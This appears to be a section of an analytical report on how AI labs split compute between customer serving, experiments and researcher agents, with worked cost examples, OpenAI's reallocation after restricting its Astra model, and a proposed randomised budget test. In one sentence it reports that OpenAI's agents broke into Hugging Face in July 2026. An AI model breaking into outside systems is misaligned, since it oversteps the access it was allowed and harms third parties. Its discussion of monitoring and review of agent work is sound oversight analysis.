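A hypothetical lab with roughly the figures Dean projects for 2026 has 4 million H100-equivalents, 28% of which serve customers. Its revenue is $45 billion, and it pays $40 billion for compute, or $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent. It moves 10% of its chips from serving to R&D for one year.

R&D, including training, rises from 70% of the compute to 80%, a gain of 400,000 H100-equivalents. Serving falls from 28% to 18%, losing more than a third of its chips. If revenue fell in proportion, the lab would lose $16 billion, enough to rent 1.6 million H100-equivalents for a year. In the rule at the start of this section, r/c is 4, because each serving chip earns $40,000 a year and a replacement costs $10,000 a year to rent.

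The loss would normally be smaller, because the lab would drop its least profitable use first. Serving free users, for example, might take up a lot of chips and bring in little money.

| Revenue lost | Amount | Compute it would have rented next year |
|---|---|---|
| 36% (in proportion to serving) | $16 billion | 1.6 million |
| 18% | $8 billion | 0.8 million |
| 9% | $4 billion | 0.4 million |
| 4% | $1.8 billion | 0.18 million |

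Counting only chips, the lab breaks even if it loses 9% of its revenue. But the lab is growing quickly, so 400,000 chips are a larger share of its research compute now than they will be next year. Dean projects compute spending of $100 billion for 2027, which would buy 10 million H100-equivalents at the same price. Suppose each dollar of lost revenue reduces that budget by a dollar, R&D goes back to 70% of the compute, and progress grows with the 0.7 power of R&D compute, the exponent implied by the Gemini researcher's guess. The move then raises progress by about 10% in the first year. If revenue falls in proportion to serving, the lab loses a little more than twice that much progress in the second year. It breaks even if it loses about 16% of its revenue.

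The result depends on whether the customers come back. If half the lost revenue stayed away for another year, the lab would have to pay for the move again out of its 2028 budget. If the extra research produced a better model a few months sooner, higher sales might cover the whole loss. Investors could also lend the lab the difference, though borrowing is harder after a sudden drop in revenue.

In this example, raising researcher inference from 4% to 6% of the lab's compute takes 80,000 H100-equivalents, only a fifth of what the lab moved. If the lab took all of these from its least profitable customers, it could run 50% more agents without cancelling any experiments. It would still need the other 320,000 to run the experiments the additional agents proposed.

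## Moving compute between uses and telling which is short

A lab that decides to run 50% more agents has to find chips for them. It can free some the same day, but others depend on contracts or on hardware that hasn't been built yet. The lab also needs to know whether more agents would help, and the everyday signs of a shortage are easy to misread.

### What a lab can change within hours

The quickest way to move compute is through the scheduler, the program that decides which job runs next. Managers can raise the priority of agents or urgent experiments, which delays other jobs. They can also interrupt running experiments. An interruptible training run regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of its weights and optimiser state, and resumes from it when chips are free.

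Interrupting an experiment wastes some compute. Suppose an experiment on 1,000 chips saves a checkpoint every hour and takes 15 minutes to restart. An interruption at a random moment wastes an average of 45 minutes, or 750 chip-hours. That is an eighth of the compute agents gain if they then use the chips for six hours, and three-quarters if they use them for one hour. Saving a checkpoint just before each interruption avoids most of this loss.

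Some of the chips that serve customers are free when demand is low. In ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology and China, Lennart Heim wondered whether labs run experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. As a rough estimate, if serving used 27% of a lab's chips and half of those were free for eight hours a night, that would free 4.5% of the lab's daily compute. This would be a useful amount, since OpenAI's agents may have used between 3% and 10% of the company's compute between August and October.

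The real gain may be smaller, because customers live in many time zones and Anthropic has more demand than it can serve. Agents can use the hours when customer demand is low more easily than experiments can. If the agents run on a model that customers also use, the lab only has to send their requests to servers where that model is already loaded. An experiment needs different software and often a block of well-connected chips.

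Labs may not move compute this freely in practice. An anonymous reader replied to Heim that research teams get fixed budgets in advance and always queue enough experiments to keep their chips busy. This is weak evidence, but such a system would explain why a lab with flexible chips might still take weeks to change its split.

### What takes months or new hardware

Changing the teams' budgets takes longer because managers have to decide which projects will get less compute. Criddle (2026), in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, reports that OpenAI moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Her account, which relies on ten current and former employees, links the change to the departure of senior staff. If a cancelled project is restarted, giving it chips again is much easier than bringing back the people who worked on it.

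The layout of a cluster also limits what it can run. A scheduler can fit many 64-chip trials into scattered gaps, but a trial on 4,000 closely linked chips has to wait until enough neighbouring jobs finish. A lab that wants more large experiments may have to reorganise its network, which can take months. Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so its engineers may have to adapt an experiment's code before it runs well on another maker's chips.

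A lab with long compute contracts can move its chips to other uses but can't easily give them up. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on compute over a decade. About 80% of that was either non-cancellable or owed whether or not the company used the capacity. If agents need less compute than planned, Anthropic will still have to pay for the chips and find other uses for them.

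A lab can only get past the limits on total power and chip supply by building. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company plans to set up its own data centres. Decisions about building require forecasts, and agent use is nearly impossible to forecast. Emberson estimates that agent use by OpenAI's researchers, measured at API prices, has recently been doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow 4,096-fold in a year, which can't happen, but nobody knows when the growth will slow. This uncertainty is another reason to prefer general-purpose chips to inference-only ones.

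### How OpenAI reused the chips from Astra

OpenAI has published the only detailed figures on how a frontier lab moved research compute at short notice. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company shut down the service that ran the software containers used in training, then soon restored it with heavy restrictions. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Compute for it fell sharply while teams adapted their work.

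On August 7, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because early evidence indicated that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. In the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the number for other models rose by 17.2%. According to OpenAI, that rise offset about 85% of the fall.

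From these percentages we can work out how much of the compute was at stake. If s is Astra's share of the reinforcement learning compute before August 7, then

0.85 × 0.592 × s = 0.172 × (1 − s)

so s is about 25%. A week later, Astra's share was about 11%, and the total had fallen by only about 2%.

Researchers were able to find other uses for most of the chips within a week because the August restrictions applied to only one model. The July restrictions affected the training system, and compute for reinforcement learning dropped. A lab's ability to move chips depends on having other work ready to run.

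The figures don't show how useful the replacement work was. Researchers may have run experiments they would otherwise have rejected. Also, most of the Astra compute between July 20 and August 6 went to testing new safety and security measures, so part of the later fall may reflect the end of those tests.

The figures cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't show a move from experiments to researcher inference either. The missing 2% could have gone to agents or pre-training, or been left unused. The median researcher's spending on agents rose steeply that summer, and researchers with fewer chips for training might well have given their agents more to do. But spending kept rising just as steeply until October, so the increase probably had other causes.

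### When experiments are short

If a lab has too little compute for experiments, jobs queue for a long time, agents sit waiting for results, and managers reject good proposals. Each of these can also happen in a lab with enough chips.

A long queue may only mean that jobs are easy to submit. Agents can write 200 variants of an experiment in the time a person takes to write one, and most may not be worth running. A queue can also exaggerate a small imbalance. If a cluster finishes 1,000 jobs a day and researchers submit 1,050, 3,000 jobs will be waiting after two months, although 5% more chips would have prevented the backlog. The average waiting time for high-priority jobs is more useful than queue length, since delays to those jobs hold up work the lab already considers important.

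Agents may wait even when there is no queue. The Athanor agents each had their own GPUs but still spent most of their time waiting, because their jobs took a long time to run. A lab should therefore measure queueing time separately from running time. More chips shorten the queue, but they shorten a job's running time only if the job can use them efficiently.

Rejected proposals are stronger evidence of a compute shortage if they were nearly as good as the accepted ones. A lab could check this by running a small random sample of what it rejected. If those experiments produced useful results about as often as the accepted ones, more chips would probably help a lot. If nearly all of them failed, the lab would gain more from better ideas. The researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed about how much labs could improve this selection. One thought GPU use was already highly optimised, while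 another expected large gains from better coordination within companies.

### When agents need more inference

A shortage of researcher inference shows up as token caps, researchers using cheaper models than they would like, and training chips sitting idle because nobody has prepared the next experiment.

Spending caps on inference affect researchers very unequally. In October, OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile used about $23,000 of inference a day at API prices, nearly ten times the median. A daily cap of $10,000 would draw loud complaints from the heaviest users but wouldn't affect most of their colleagues. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, suggests that a few users are comfortable running many agents while most are more hesitant. If so, a bigger token budget would do little for the typical researcher. A lab may also impose caps to discourage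 waste or to avoid running more agents than it can monitor.

A cheaper model may be the better choice for some tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, so a smaller model might do that job well enough. They succeeded only 25% of the time when writing code for inference and serving, and more tokens won't necessarily help with tasks they do badly. The better test is whether researchers who switch to a cheaper model need more experiments or corrections to get the same result.

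Idle training chips are ambiguous too. The scheduler may be collecting enough of them for a large run, or a job may have failed overnight. On TasteVal, the chip was idle for part of a typical run while the agents planned and wrote code, even though nothing limited the Researcher's tokens. Either more agents per chip or a second experiment waiting to run would have filled those gaps. OpenAI reports that its agents launched training runs successfully only 35% of the time, so some delays would remain even with unlimited inference.

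### When people can't keep up

Agents can also produce more work than people can direct. Results then go unread, and plans either wait for approval or start without review.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agent time at OpenAI rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16. If every six hours of agent time produces one plan or result that takes 20 minutes to review, each researcher's daily review time has grown from 13 minutes to about two and a half hours. Another doubling of agent time would raise it to five hours, leaving little time for other work.

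It is hard to skip reading the agents' work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which looks finished can need substantial correction. Specialists at OpenAI also credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some pre-training researchers said they had developed solutions jointly with agents. Planning made up a tiny fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote between January and August.

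Many unread results need no attention, for example because an agent has summarised them correctly or an earlier experiment has made them irrelevant. Having no backlog can be worse than having one if people approve plans without reading them. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how researchers divide their time and looking back at how well their oversight worked. A lab could combine the two by having experts re-examine a random sample of approved plans. If they often find serious mistakes, the lab is short of careful review even though its approval queue is empty.

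Extra safeguards can worsen this shortage. Kahn quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expects AI progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". A lab in that position might have enough chips for both agents and experiments but be unwilling to run them.

OpenAI's survey of 101 research staff gives some indirect evidence about people and compute. To keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median respondent would give up 30% of the team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If these losses are equally bad, and output is a power function of compute and staff with exponents a and b, then

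0.7<sup>a</sup> = 0.6<sup>b</sup>

and a is about 1.4 times b. Losing 1% of the compute would hurt a little more than losing 1% of the staff. But compute costs far more, since even the lower of the earlier estimates of OpenAI's R&D compute per researcher is many times a typical salary. So an extra dollar would do more good if it paid for staff, provided the lab could hire people as good as those it has. The calculation takes hypothetical answers rather literally, and the teams may not have counted the largest training runs as their own compute.

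### OpenAI's record number of experiments

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as we would expect if a shortage of research labour had been limiting experiments. But OpenAI says its available compute also grew significantly over the same period.

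The two explanations are hard to separate because

experiments per person = chip-hours per person / chip-hours per experiment

If each person got twice as many chip-hours and experiments stayed the same size, the number of experiments per person would double even if agents contributed nothing. With chip-hours per person unchanged, the number could double only if experiments became half as large, which agents could cause by making small tests easier to write. TechRadar reports that researchers can now test experimental tools in one day instead of several.

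The restrictions in August might also have raised the number. When Astra's share of the compute fell, researchers moved to other models, some of which may have been smaller. Four 160-chip-hour trials use the same compute as one 640-chip-hour trial but count as four experiments. OpenAI has not said whether this happened.

A record number of experiments also doesn't show what is short now. Even when a lab runs more experiments than ever, its queue can grow if agents propose them faster than the lab runs them. To interpret the record, we would need the average size of the experiments, the time they spent in the queue, and the proportion that changed what the lab did next. The last matters most, since a lab could set a record every month by running many trivial tests.

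### A test with random budgets

A lab could test which kind of compute is short by randomly varying its teams' budgets. Some teams would get 20% more tokens for their agents, some 20% more GPU time for experiments, some both, and some neither. An independent group that doesn't know the budgets would then measure progress, counting only improvements that can be reproduced on a larger model. The number of experiments would be a poor measure of progress, because extra GPU time almost guarantees more of them.

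These results are invented, for teams whose agents use 10% of their compute:

| Extra budget | Share of the team's compute it costs | Gain in progress |
|---|---|---|
| 20% more tokens | 2% | 3% |
| 20% more GPU time | 18% | 10% |
| Both | 20% | 20% |

The tokens add almost three times as much progress per chip-hour as the GPU time, so this lab should move some compute from experiments to agents. The GPU time seems to help more because it uses nine times as many chips.

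The last row shows how well agents and experiments can replace each other. If the elasticity of substitution were 1, the separate gains would multiply to about 13%. The actual gain of 20% fits an elasticity of about 0.1, which means the two are needed in nearly fixed proportions. The lab should therefore move only a small amount of compute and then test again.

The main difficulty is noise. If progress varies between teams by 30% of the average, reliably detecting a 10% gain would take about 140 teams in each group, which is more than any lab is likely to have. A lab could instead switch each team between its normal and larger budgets and compare the team with itself. If a team's progress varies by 10% from one period to the next, about 16 teams would be enough to detect the 10% gain. Detecting the 3% gain from tokens would still require about 170 teams, or far more periods.

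Switching teams between budgets makes the comparison less reliable, because a discovery made with the larger budget still helps after the budget shrinks. Teams also share tools and ideas, so one team's extra compute can help the others. If the extra GPU time comes out of a common queue, other teams will wait longer, which would exaggerate the benefit. The lab would have to set chips aside for the test and forbid teams to trade their allowances.

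Chan and colleagues recommend randomised comparisons between people and AI systems, though they warn that these take much more effort than ordinary evaluations or staff surveys. Varying compute budgets as well would make such a trial even larger. Comparing the OpenAI teams that relied on Astra in August with those that didn't would take less effort. But OpenAI didn't choose those teams at random, and the restrictions changed how the teams worked as well as how many chips they had.

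The test should also include people. Some teams could get an experienced colleague whose only job is to read results and check plans. If those teams improve and the others hardly change, the lab is short of human direction, and more tokens or GPUs won't help much until it has more people to direct the work.
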